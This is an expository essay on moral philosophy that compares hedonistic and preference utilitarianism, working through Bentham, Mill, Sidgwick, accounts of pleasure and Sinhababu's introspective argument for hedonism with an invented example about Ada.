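# Justifying utilitarianism by experience or by preference satisfaction

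## What the two kinds of utilitarianism claim

Utilitarianism is the view that one should do whatever will bring about the most good, where the good depends on how well things go for individuals, usually called their welfare or well-being. Jeremy Bentham first set it out clearly in 1789, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century, and economists have strongly influenced it throughout. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go better or worse in itself, and hedonistic utilitarianism, also called classical utilitarianism, adopts this account. Preference utilitarianism adopts the preference-satisfaction view, on which a life goes better to the extent that what the individual wants is the case, whether or not they feel or know it.

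It helps to take the theory apart before comparing the versions. One part is an account of welfare. Another is a rule for combining: add up the welfare of all the individuals, and count one outcome as better than another exactly when its total is greater. Economists call this sum-ranking. The remaining part is a rule for acting, which is to bring about the greatest total one can. In symbols, the goodness of an outcome is

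W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where n is the number of individuals and each w is the welfare of one of them. The right act is the one whose outcome has the largest W.

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide the theory slightly differently, into welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism. Welfarism is the thesis that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Consequentialism is the thesis that one should choose acts by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism does not specify what welfare is, so Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, lists hedonism separately, as one of several principles that a utilitarian may keep or replace.

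It is possible to accept some parts of utilitarianism without the others. As Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?*, someone who ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person is a welfarist who has dropped the sum. A rule utilitarian keeps the sum but uses it to choose rules, then judges each act by whether it follows the best rules. Both still have to decide what w measures, as does anyone who thinks welfare is only one good among many. Hedonists and preference utilitarians disagree only about w. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, shows this in notation where the same function can take as its inputs either people's preferences, which Ng labels "preference welfarism", or their happiness, labelled "welfare welfarism".

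### Ada and Ben

An invented case shows how much w can matter. Ada wants to be told if her late partner deceived her. He did, and a friend of hers has the proof. Learning this will hurt Ada a good deal. Ben, who knew Ada and her partner, would mildly prefer that the friend kept quiet, though he will feel nothing either way. Suppose we can measure everyone's pleasure on one common scale and the strength of everyone's preferences on another, leaving aside for now how we would do it. Silence scores zero, and telling Ada scores as follows:

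| Effect of telling Ada | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Preference satisfaction | +6 | −2 | +4 |

A hedonistic utilitarian who trusts these figures will stay silent, since −10 is less than 0, while a preference utilitarian will tell her, since +4 is more. Both accept the same facts, add in the same way and aim at the greatest total.

Adding Ada's −10 to her +6 as a compromise would be a mistake, because the +6 already includes her aversion to the hurt. She knows the news will hurt and wants it anyway. The case also needs no exchange rate between pleasure and preference, because each theory uses only its own row. Ben's −2 reflects a wish about Ada's life. Nothing in his own experience depends on that wish, but it counts at full strength unless the preference utilitarian gives a reason to exclude wishes of that sort.

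Neither row includes Ada's possible right to the truth, or a promise the friend may have made to the partner to keep quiet. A utilitarian of either kind cares about these only insofar as they affect w. Sen and Williams complain that both versions treat people as mere "locations of their respective utilities", where "utility" is the economists' word for whatever number stands in for welfare.

On the preference view, what counts is whether the world is as a person wants it to be, whether or not they feel satisfied. People often do feel satisfied when they get what they want, and that feeling is a pleasure, so the view can be confused with hedonism about one particular pleasure. Broome calls this "a bad mistake" and gives the example of a parent who wants their children to prosper after the parent's death. If the children do prosper, the parent's preference is satisfied, although the parent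 is no longer alive to feel satisfied.

People usually want what would make them happiest. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) guesses that his own self-regarding preferences agree with what would make him happiest about 90 per cent of the time. His example of an exception is a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. This is one person's guess about himself, but if something similar holds generally, the two theories will agree about most ordinary choices, and arguments for one over the other will have to rely on unusual choices or on something other than particular cases.

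### Scales, and comparing one person with another

The example helped itself to numbers. Three different kinds of information lie behind them, and a sum needs all three.

Suppose Ada would most like to hear the truth from her friend, would next prefer to read it in a letter, and would least like never to know it. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. An ordinal scale represents only the ranking, so the two sets of numbers are equivalent on it. A cardinal scale also represents the relative sizes of the gaps, so on it the two sets differ. In the first set, the step from letter to friend is as big as the step from never knowing to letter, while in the second it is 98 times as big. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both cardinal scales of temperature. They have different zeros and units, but the ratio between any two rises in temperature is the same on both. Every number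 on a cardinal scale can be multiplied by the same positive number a and increased by the same number b without losing information.

We can't add up preferences from ordinal information, because it gives only their order. In Ada's case, we learn only that she would rather know than not. We could record that as +6 or as +1, and with +1 the preference total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which favors silence.

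Cardinal information about each person separately is not enough either. If two towns each have an evenly marked thermometer with no unit label, people in each town can work out that the morning rise was twice the afternoon rise, but no one can work out which town warmed up more. Similarly, multiplying all of Ben's numbers by four preserves every fact about how his own preferences compare with one another. But his −2 becomes −8, so the total is now 6 − 8 = −2 and the recommendation flips again. The answer in the original table depended on the claim that Ada's wish is three times as strong as Ben's, which is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that sets one person's level or gain of welfare against another's.

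The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as "Ada is worse off than Ben", from comparisons of gains and losses, or units, such as "Ada gains three times what Ben loses". The utilitarian sum needs only comparisons of units. Suppose we replace each person's w by a·w + b, where a is positive and the same for everyone but b can differ from person to person. When we subtract the total for silence from the total for telling, the b's cancel, leaving a times the original difference, which has the same sign as before. If a varies from person to person, the sign can change, as it did when we stretched Ben's scale. So the sum still ranks outcomes correctly when people's scales have different zeros, as long as the same people exist in both outcomes. A rule that ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is needs comparisons of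 levels but not of units.

Someone who rejects all interpersonal comparisons must give up more than utilitarianism. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider a list of rules for ranking outcomes by people's welfare. When we have only each person's own ordering, the only rule on the list that still works is dictatorship, which follows the welfare of one fixed individual and ignores everybody else.

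Sen warns against an easy way to get comparable units, which is to define the scales so that equal numbers stand for equal moral importance. If Ada's friend wrote down −2 for Ben because she thought his wish ought not to count for much, the total would only reflect the moral opinion she already held. Sen remarks that this route to utilitarianism is uncontroversial "mainly because it says so little". For the sum to guide anyone, w has to measure something that exists before the moral judgement, such as how much a thing hurts or how strongly someone wants it.

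### From pleasure to preference

Bentham measured welfare in pleasure and pain, and so did W. S. Jevons, who brought Bentham's ideas into economics in the 1870s. In the first decades of the twentieth century economists began to state their theory in terms of preferences instead. The result was neater, and they thought it rested on firmer evidence, because they could observe what people choose but not what people feel. Later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Those numbers form a cardinal scale, but whether they measure welfare has long been disputed. Economists who then turned to moral theory, John Harsanyi among them, continued to write in terms of preferences. Many philosophers adopted the preference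 view for other reasons. They doubted that pleasure was a single quantity, or thought that achievement and love were good for people apart from any pleasure they bring, and concluded that what is good for someone is what that person values. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that supplies any experience one likes, and his example persuaded many readers that hedonism was false. Few philosophers, however, were content with people's actual preferences, which may rest on haste or false information. Richard Brandt and others looked instead to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if fully informed and reasoning without error. By the end of the century some version of the preference view was the usual one, though hedonism has since regained some support.

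### What would count as more than intuition

Many people who consider Ada's case will feel sure that her friend should tell her, and will count it against hedonism that it implies the opposite. Philosophers usually call a judgement like this an intuition, meaning that someone finds it convincing without having an argument for it. Sen distinguishes two ways of criticising a moral principle, apart from asking whether it appeals to us directly. We can test it on particular cases, as with Ada, or against a more general principle that we consider more fundamental. Testing on cases relies on intuition again. A justification of utilitarianism that goes beyond intuition, if there is one, should carry some weight with a person who does not already share the intuition, so it has to start from premises of another kind.

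Utilitarians have tried four starting points. Sidgwick looked for axioms that are self-evident on careful reflection, a method that de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2017), in *Justification*, compare to Descartes' search for a foundation. Skelton (2008), in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, counts six such axioms. It is open to question whether this method avoids intuition or only appeals to a more abstract and better-tested kind. Other philosophers have started from experience, arguing that anyone who attends closely to their own pleasure or pain can observe that it is good or bad, much as they can observe that it is intense. This argument, if it worked, would favour hedonism in particular. R. M. Hare started from the meaning of moral words. He argued that anyone who uses "ought" properly must give equal weight to everyone's equal interests, and that this leads to utilitarianism. Harsanyi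 started from axioms of rational choice, which are conditions that a sensible person's decisions under uncertainty should meet. Broome notes that this theory of rationality "is not itself a moral theory", which is a large part of its attraction here. However, Harsanyi's argument is mainly a defence of adding, and it supports a conclusion about welfare only if one also grants that the numbers being added measure welfare.

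Instead of any of these, most moral philosophers use the method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant one in the field. They start with considered judgements, made calmly and with adequate information, and look for principles that would fit and explain them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, they revise whichever seems less secure given all the relevant arguments, and carry on until the two agree. The method allows someone who is sure that the friend should tell Ada to give up hedonism. It also allows the same person to give up the judgement instead, if they notice that they had been picturing Ada as relieved in the end, which the example rules out.

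The best-known critics of reflective equilibrium include several utilitarians. Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so a perfectly coherent set of such beliefs could still be fiction. Hare suspected that many of these beliefs were prejudices, and Peter Singer has argued that some are emotional reactions that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. Defenders reply that the method should take these considerations into account, and that we should give up any judgement they undermine. Singer finds a method this accommodating "close to vacuous". For the choice between pleasure and preference, the more pressing worry is the practical one that two careful people who begin with opposite judgements about Ada may each reach equilibrium and still disagree, with no further arguments to offer each other. That is a good reason to want one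 of the four routes to succeed, but it is not evidence that one does.

In *The Appeal of Utilitarianism*, Shaver (2004) notes that utilitarianism still troubles its critics even though no argument for it is generally respected. He argues that it survives largely because of its welfarism, and that the value of welfare needs no such argument. This is plausible, since hardly anyone asks for a proof that it matters how Ada's life goes for her. But a hedonist and a preference utilitarian can both accept this and still disagree about what makes her life go well, so it doesn't settle whether the friend should speak. It also doesn't favour adding up people's welfare, because someone who ranks outcomes by how the worst-off individual fares is a welfarist too.

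## Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick on why happiness is the good

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the three founders of utilitarianism, were all hedonists. They knew that someone could accept that welfare matters but deny that it consists of pleasure, and each answered this objection differently.

### Bentham's two masters

Bentham begins *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He writes that they determine what we do, and that they alone point out what we ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) distinguishes two doctrines here. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people act only to get pleasure or avoid pain. Ethical hedonism is the claim that pleasure is the only good and that acts are right to the extent that they tend to produce it or prevent pain.

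Ethical hedonism does not follow from psychological hedonism. Someone who only pursued pleasure might still be better off for a friendship or knowledge gained along the way. Also, according to psychological hedonism, people pursue their own pleasure, whereas under Bentham's principle of utility, people should serve everyone's. Bentham's practical answer was that law, public opinion and religion can attach penalties and rewards to acts so that self-interested people serve the general happiness. This explains how to get people to follow the principle, but not why the general happiness should be the aim.

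Bentham came to treat the claim that people act from self-interest as a working assumption. He wrote in 1830 that it would be a good enough basis for political institutions even if it held in only a bare majority of cases. He also noticed that if "interest" covers everything a person might pursue, then "people pursue their interest" is a tautology. A rough generalisation can support a constitution but not an argument that pleasure is the only good, since every exception is a case of somebody seeking something other than pleasure.

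Bentham does not think he can prove his principle. He argues that whatever we use to prove everything else cannot itself be proved, and that giving such a proof is "as impossible as it is needless". Instead, he asks anyone who rejects the principle whether they have another one or only a feeling of approval. If it is only a feeling, he asks whether everyone else must obey it or each person may follow their own. He thinks the first option is despotism, and that the second creates as many standards of right as there are people and puts an end to argument.

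This argument works well against someone who condemns a practice merely because it disgusts them. It does little against a preference utilitarian, who also judges acts by their effects on people and does not appeal to private disgust. Bentham never addressed that opponent, partly because he defined "utility" as whatever tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good or happiness, and remarked in passing that these all come to the same thing. Whether Ada's friend should tell her the truth depends on whether he is right about that.

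### The calculus

In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham explains how to measure pleasure and pain. For one person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. When we assess an act, we also consider its fecundity, which is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and its purity, which is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. Bentham admits that these two are, strictly speaking, features of the act, not the pleasure. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected.

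The procedure is to add up all the pleasures the act would bring one person, immediately and later, and subtract all the pains. We then do the same for everyone else affected and add the results together.

Ada's −10 could arise as follows. Suppose the news would hurt her at intensity 3 for four days. Bentham gives no formula in this chapter, but multiplying intensity by duration gives −12. Her friend would sit with her, which would bring a pleasure of intensity 1 for two days, or +2. Ada's balance is then −10, and since Ben's is 0, the total is also −10. If there were only an even chance that the friend could stay, the +2 would count as +1 and the total would be −11.

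Bentham did not expect anyone to work through this before every decision. He thought of it as an ideal that ordinary deliberation can approach, and he claimed that it already does when people see their own interest clearly. His example is an estate in land, whose price varies with how long the buyer will hold it, how sure the buyer is of getting it and how soon. He concedes that nobody considers the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, since that depends on what each owner does with it. So his example supports the dimensions we can measure as time or probability, but not the measurement of intensity, which we would need in order to add Ada's pain to anyone else's pleasure.

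Bentham gives no argument for adding up interests across people. He says that a community is a "fictitious body" made up of its members, and concludes that its interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". If a community is nothing more than its members, its interest must depend on theirs in some way, but it could depend on how the worst-off member fares rather than on the sum.

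In *Bentham's felicific calculus*, Mitchell (1918) lists the assumption that we can add different people's happiness among the postulates Bentham needed. Binmore (2011) reports in *Jeremy Bentham* that Bentham himself called it a "fictitious postulatum" and likened adding different people's utilities to adding apples to pears. Bentham made the assumption anyway because he saw no other way to reason about politics.

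### Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, agrees with Bentham that ultimate ends do not admit of proof in the ordinary sense. But Mill also thinks that the word has a larger meaning, in which a proof is any set of considerations that can lead a reasonable person to accept or reject a doctrine. His own considerations, with "happiness" meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, run roughly as follows:

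1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. So the general happiness is a good to the aggregate of all persons.
5. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the things that have become part of it.
6. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

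Critics have mostly attacked the move from "desired" to "desirable" and the move from each person to the aggregate.

Mill argues that the only possible evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring". The fact that people desire a thing proves only that they can desire it, and they can desire things that aren't worth desiring, such as revenge.

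The best defence of Mill is that he offers desire as evidence of what is desirable, not as a definition of it. He has just asked which of our faculties could judge ends as the senses judge facts, and desire is his answer. Both the senses and desire can mislead us. A driver who sees water on a hot road has some evidence of water until he gets closer, and someone may want a job but stop wanting it after a month in it. Understood this way, the premise is modest and hard to do without. As Mill says, if nobody in practice treated happiness as an end, no argument could convince anyone that it was one.

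Even so, the comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust our eyes partly because we know how objects cause us to see them, and Mill has no similar account of how a thing's worth would cause us to want it. His analogy therefore gives no reason to change their mind to someone who doubts that wanting is a guide to worth. Most of us find it plausible that what people want, on reflection and with experience, is some guide to what is good for them. But that is still an intuition, although a more general one than a verdict about Ada.

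The step from each person's happiness to the general happiness looks weaker at first. An aggregate of people has no desires of its own, and each person may want only their own happiness. Sidgwick objected that many desires, each for a different portion of the general happiness, do not add up to a desire for the whole in any one person.

When Henry Jones asked about the sentence, Mill replied in a letter of June 1868, which the Online Library of Liberty reproduces in its edition of his correspondence. Mill wrote that he meant only that since A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, "the sum of all these goods must be a good". He did not mean that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, though he thought it would be in a good state of society and education.

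This clears him of the crudest version of the fallacy. But in the book each person's happiness was a good *to that person*, and in the letter it is simply a good. An egoist accepts only the first description. Mill's best defence is that A's happiness is worth having because of how it feels, and how it feels doesn't depend on its being A's, so B's happiness must be worth having for the same reason. I think many people would find this convincing, but it relies on the impartiality that the egoist denies.

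Utilitarianism also requires the claim that a larger sum of happiness is always better. Suppose one policy gives A and B ten units of happiness each, and another gives A twenty-five and B none. Someone who prefers the equal policy can agree that each total is a good without agreeing that the larger one is better. Mill makes the claim in a footnote to the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he says that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable whoever feels them, and that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to any other measurable quantity. He regards this as part of what the principle of utility means. Binmore complains that Mill apparently felt no need to ask why we should add utilities. That is a little harsh, since the letter and the footnote show that Mill saw the issue, but neither contains an argument that would persuade someone who prefers the equal policy.

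### Desire as evidence for pleasure

So far Mill has argued that happiness is a good. To show that it is the only one, he needs the claim that people desire nothing else for its own sake. He accepts the obvious counterexamples, that people want virtue for itself and also money, which at first is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". We first want money for what it buys, and by association we come to want to possess it, sometimes more than we want to spend it. At that point, according to Mill, money has become part of our happiness.

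But if happiness is pleasure, then the pleasure of having money is the part of happiness, not the money itself, and it isn't clear that the miser wants that pleasure. Ada is a harder case for Mill, since she wants the truth and expects it to hurt. Mill could reply that the idea of knowing pleases her, or that the idea of not knowing pains her. Even if he is right, we can enjoy thinking about something without that enjoyment being what we want. Broome's parent may well enjoy picturing her children thriving after her death, but what she wants is for them to thrive.

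Mill concludes that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". He thinks anyone can confirm this through practised self-observation and observation of others. Observation can show that two names belong to one thing, as when astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. But if Mill is right, the evidence can't favour pleasure over desire, because "good because it is pleasant" and "good because someone wants it" would describe the same fact. If he is wrong, and desire and pleasure can occur separately, then Ada and the parent seem to want something other than pleasure.

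Sobel (2002), in *Varieties of Hedonism*, considers a weaker claim that Mill might fall back on, that every desire originally arose through association with pleasure. Sobel argues that even if this is true, it shows only that hedonism was true of us at the beginning, since the process of association may have changed what is good for us along with what we want. The hedonist would need to add that we stop wanting things once we see that they no longer bring us pleasure. A desire that lingered after that would look like a fading habit, and we could reasonably ignore it. Some desires are surely like this, but Sobel points out that many people would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied fool, that they have plenty of chances to act on this preference, and that there is no reason to expect more information to remove it.

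A hedonist can consistently use desire as evidence of what is good without equating the two, just as we use a thermometer reading as evidence of heat. But the hedonist then needs everyone's desires to be for pleasure. If some are for knowledge or for the welfare of one's children, Mill's own kind of evidence counts against him. It might show that knowledge is good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it. Or it might show that the good is getting what one wants, and that pleasure seemed to be the good because people so often want it.

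Mill gives desire an even larger role when he ranks pleasures by quality. If people who know two pleasures well would not give up one of them for any amount of the other, he counts it as the higher pleasure. Their preference, rather than the amount of pleasure, then decides how much a pleasure is worth. Sobel thinks this test threatens to become a complete theory of value by itself and make hedonism redundant. He also cites an objection from Elizabeth Anderson, who would not give up reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or chocolate for any amount of fiction, so that by Mill's test each would be higher than the other.

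### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick thought it plain that people want things other than pleasure, so he could not use Mill's proof. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he relied on self-evident axioms instead. Of the six that Skelton counts, these are the best known:

- **Impartiality**, which Sidgwick calls justice. If an act is right for me, it is right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are relevantly similar. That we are two different people is not a reason to treat the cases differently.
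- **Prudence.** A good does not matter more or less merely because it comes earlier or later in one's life.
- **Benevolence.** From an impartial point of view, one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another, and a rational being should aim at good in general and not only at some part of it.

Sidgwick's principle of prudence conflicts with Bentham's view that a pleasure is worth more when it is nearer in time. Sidgwick would give a distant pleasure less weight only if it were less certain, and Bentham had already listed certainty as a separate dimension.

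None of these principles specifies what is good. They would seem about equally evident whether we read "good" as pleasure or as preference satisfaction. Benevolence requires Ada's friend not to favour Ada's good over an equal good of Ben's, but it doesn't help the friend decide whether the truth would be good for Ada.

The axioms also give less support than they seem to for adding up different people's good. An egoist who thinks everyone should look after themselves satisfies impartiality. Benevolence comes much closer to utilitarianism, but Sidgwick reaches it by treating the general good as a whole made up of individuals' goods, which we compare and then combine. Someone who believes a gain matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off will reject benevolence as Sidgwick understands it, and he could only ask them to reconsider.

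### Self-interest against benevolence

Sidgwick found it just as hard to deny that it is reasonable for a person to seek their own greatest happiness on the whole. This principle goes further than the axiom of prudence, which is only that we should not favour one part of our life over another. Egoists defend it on the ground that the distinction between one person and another is real and important. I have only my own life to live, and it seems reasonable for me to care about how it goes in a way that I don't care about the lives of strangers.

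Suppose that a doctor in a town with an epidemic will lose 30 units of happiness over her life if she stays, and that her patients will gain 50. She has a benevolent reason to stay and a self-interested reason to leave. If she defended leaving on the ground that her happiness is good from everyone's point of view, Sidgwick could reply that her patients' happiness is too, and that they would gain more than she would lose. But if she claims only that she has most reason to pursue her own happiness, he has no reply. Mill passed over the same gap in his letter, between "good to that person" and "good".

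Sidgwick saw that the two principles would never conflict if God, or some moral order in the universe, compensated people for what they lost by doing their duty. He did not think the needs of ethics entitled him to assert that this happens. Without that assumption, he concluded, reason cannot settle what we should do when duty and interest diverge, and we will follow whichever non-rational impulse is stronger. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason.

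The problem arises on either account of welfare, since describing the doctor's choice in terms of preferences produces the same conflict. It matters for Sidgwick's method because he held that real axioms must be consistent with each other. If these two principles conflict, at least one of them is not an axiom, however evident it seemed to him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, who was once a preference utilitarian, have since tried to discredit the egoist principle by arguing that evolution would have led us to believe it whether or not it was true.

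### Why only desirable consciousness

Since the axioms leave the good unspecified, Sidgwick needed a separate argument for hedonism. He works by elimination.

Sidgwick argues that virtue can't be the whole of the good, because being virtuous largely means promoting the good, so the definition would be circular. Life can't be the good either, because a living body without consciousness has nothing we would choose for its own sake, and a conscious life full of pain is not worth choosing. He concludes that anything good in itself must be found in desirable conscious life.

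That still leaves some rivals to happiness. A person might value knowing the truth over merely feeling that they know it, or real freedom over the feeling of freedom. Like what Ada wishes for, these are relations between a mind and the world, and two people with identical feelings could differ in them.

Sidgwick first asks us to reflect calmly on such a relation, apart from any effect it has on anyone's consciousness now or later. He believes we will find that we don't value it. He then argues that people commonly praise knowledge, freedom and beauty roughly to the extent that these make people happy. Finally, he asks how anyone who recognises several ultimate goods would weigh them against each other, and says he knows of no workable way except to measure them all by happiness.

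Sidgwick's demand for a common measure is a serious difficulty for people who believe in many separate goods, but preference utilitarians can meet it by using the strength of preferences. His appeal to common opinion doesn't favor either theory, because if people mostly want what makes them happy, they will tend to praise the same things whichever theory is true. So against the preference view he can appeal only to the verdict he expects from calm reflection, and many readers who reflect calmly on cases such as Nozick's experience machine reach the opposite verdict. Sidgwick acknowledged that this part of his argument is an appeal to intuition.

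### Two accounts of pleasure

The discussion so far has not needed a definition of pleasure. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and one of their answers is surprisingly close to their opponents' view.

On the felt-quality account, all pleasures share a feeling that makes them pleasures. Sobel attributes a version to Bentham and, with more hesitation, to Mill. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, defends a modern version with three claims: all pleasures share one feeling and all pains share another; the size of a pleasure or pain depends only on its intensity and duration; and the welfare in a life is the total size of its pleasures minus the total size of its pains. Nelson argues that this theory is at least as plausible as its rivals, and that its simplicity can then be a reason to prefer it.

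The standard objection is that nobody can find the common feeling. Sobel compares walking barefoot through grass with someone you love, winning a tense tennis match, eating a good burger and working through a hard philosophical problem. He says we would not understand an instruction to maximise the sensation these have in common. Sidgwick had also looked for a common quality, and could find only that all these feelings seemed desirable. Sobel adds an argument from William Alston. An intense sensation usually takes over our attention, so if pleasure were a sensation, a pianist who enjoyed playing more would find it harder to concentrate on the piano, when in fact it gets easier.

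Some hedonists reply that the common quality need not be a separate sensation. Shelly Kagan has suggested that pleasantness might be a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness. A whisper and a trumpet have little else in common, but we can still compare their loudness. Nobody listens to the loudness instead of the music, so the analogy answers Alston's example of the pianist. It does less to explain Sidgwick's failure to find a common quality, because most people notice loudness without being told to look for it.

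The alternative, which Sidgwick chose, is to define pleasure by our attitude to an experience. He defines it as a feeling that the person "at the time of feeling it implicitly or explicitly apprehends to be desirable", when they consider it only as a feeling, apart from its causes and consequences. Brandt replaced the judgement with a want: an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. Sobel objects to the details, arguing that someone can thoroughly enjoy a visit to Graceland and, because it was so satisfying, have no wish to go again.

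Chris Heathwood's version avoids this objection. He holds that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants it, at that moment, for its own sake. The visitor to Graceland can want each part of the visit while it lasts and want nothing more afterwards. His account also explains how burgers and philosophy can both be pleasant without feeling alike.

But this account makes hedonism much like a preference theory. A pleasure is now an experience that satisfies a present want about one's own experience, and the natural measure of its size is the strength of that want. Hedonism still differs in counting only wants about one's own experience. Sobel asks what could justify this restriction. The hedonist can claim that wants about the rest of the world are really wants for states of mind, that they are moral concerns with no bearing on the person's own welfare, or that they are irrational.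 Sobel thinks that many ordinary wants fit neither of the first two descriptions, and that calling them irrational begs the question. The hedonist has one independent reason for the restriction, which is that it seems odd for a person's welfare to change when nothing in their experience does. But a preference theorist can find this odd too, and can add the same restriction to a preference theory.

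Fred Feldman's hedonism reaches a similar result from a different starting point. He takes the basic kind of pleasure to be an attitude, being pleased that something is the case, which, as Nelson notes, need not have any felt quality. Heathwood argued in 2006 that being pleased that something is so is just wanting it to be so while believing that it is. If that is right, Feldman's theory matches a preference theory on which a want counts as satisfied whenever the person believes it is. On both theories, Ada benefits fully because she believed that her partner was faithful, whereas on the ordinary preference view she does not benefit, because he was in fact unfaithful.

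Sidgwick might avoid this result because he wrote "apprehends to be desirable" and not "wants". If the person is recognising that a feeling is worth having, the feeling already has value, which need not depend on the person wanting it. But Sidgwick had found nothing else that pleasures share, so it is hard to say what the person would be recognising. Pleasure gives us a reason independent of our wants only if we want an experience because it is pleasant, and not if it is pleasant because we want it.

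Hedonists of either kind will give Ada's friend the same advice. On the attitude account, the −10 measures how strongly Ada would want her feelings to stop during those four days, and her wish to know the truth is still not counted. But a hedonist who accepts this account has to explain why Ada's wants about her own feelings count towards her welfare while her wish about her partner does not. The hedonist can avoid having to explain this only by finding the common feeling that Sidgwick looked for.

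## Whether introspection can show that pleasure is good

Some recent hedonists believe that all pleasures share a feeling that Sidgwick failed to find. They hold that anyone who attends to this feeling can tell that it is good, much as they can tell that a sound is loud. If they are right, hedonism rests on something closer to observation than to moral intuition. Preference utilitarians could not use this argument, because Ada can't find out whether her partner was faithful by attending to her own experience.

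Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, gives a detailed version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions.
3. So people hold many false moral beliefs.
4. When false beliefs about a topic are this common, we should keep only those that come from a reliable process.
5. Introspection, in the sense of attending to an experience to find out what it is like, is a reliable process.
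6. By introspection we find that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad.
7. No other source of moral beliefs is reliable.
8. So we should believe that pleasure is good and displeasure bad, along with whatever follows from that, and give up our other moral beliefs.

Without steps 5 and 6, this would be an argument for giving up every moral belief we have.

### The case against other moral beliefs

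Sinhababu illustrates moral disagreement mainly with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu's other examples are slavery, genocide, sexual morality and the treatment of animals. Some of these disputes look like disagreements about facts, since people who eat meat often believe that the animals don't suffer much. He thinks that in many such cases people held the moral view first and then adopted a factual belief that suited it.

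Sinhababu argues that if human beings in general form many false moral beliefs, each of us should expect to have some too. In the same way, most of us have never seen our own appendix but believe we have one because other people have turned out to have one.

Sinhababu defends step 7 by arguing that any process that produces most of our moral beliefs must also have produced a large share of the false ones. This counts against ordinary moral intuition and against reflective equilibrium, which starts from such intuitions. He thinks that analysing moral concepts is reliable, but that it can show only how the concepts are related, for example that a wrong act can't also be right. It can't show that anything is good.

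One could object that Sinhababu treats moral intuition as a single process. A slave owner who thought slavery permissible had a strong motive for thinking so. Someone who judges calmly, with good information and nothing at stake, might be using a more reliable process, even if we call both "intuition". Sinhababu grants that it is hard to say where one process ends and another begins. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he allows that a second reliable source might turn up, but he asks for evidence of its reliability that doesn't assume which moral beliefs are true. It is hard to think of such evidence for calm moral judgement. To that extent, he has given us a reason to be less confident that Ada's friend should tell her the truth.

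Being less confident of this is different from believing that the truth is worth nothing to Ada. Sinhababu accepts the difference, and says hedonists should doubt that there are other goods, not deny it. In *Naturalistic Arguments* he tries to go further by appealing to simplicity. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O without testing all water, because that was simpler than supposing that two different things always occur together. He suggests that we should likewise conclude that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, because pleasure is the only good that a reliable process has discovered. But the chemists' tests could have revealed a sample with a different composition, whereas introspection tells us only about experience, so it would not have revealed a good outside experience even if there were one.

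### The brightness of yellow

To explain step 6, Sinhababu asks us to look at a lemon. If we attend to the experience of yellow, we notice that it is bright, and if yellow replaces black in our visual field, we notice more brightness than before. He thinks that when we attend to pleasure we notice, in the same way, that it is good, and that when pleasure increases we notice that things have got better. He reports that he occasionally doubts this, but that eating or drinking something that tastes nice convinces him again.

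Like Kagan's comparison with loudness, the comparison with brightness offers a reply to people who think that pleasures have nothing in common. Seeing a lemon and seeing a sunny sky are very different experiences, but both are bright.

Sinhababu accepts that introspection can get details wrong, especially when we are upset or expect to feel something else. But we can also misjudge what we see, and nobody concludes that sight is generally unreliable. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher known for his doubts about introspection, concedes that we can tell whether we are in serious pain. Sinhababu compares himself to Galileo, who turned a telescope on Jupiter after it had proved accurate about distant things on earth. He argues that introspection has proved accurate about the non-moral features of experience, so we should expect it to be accurate about goodness too.

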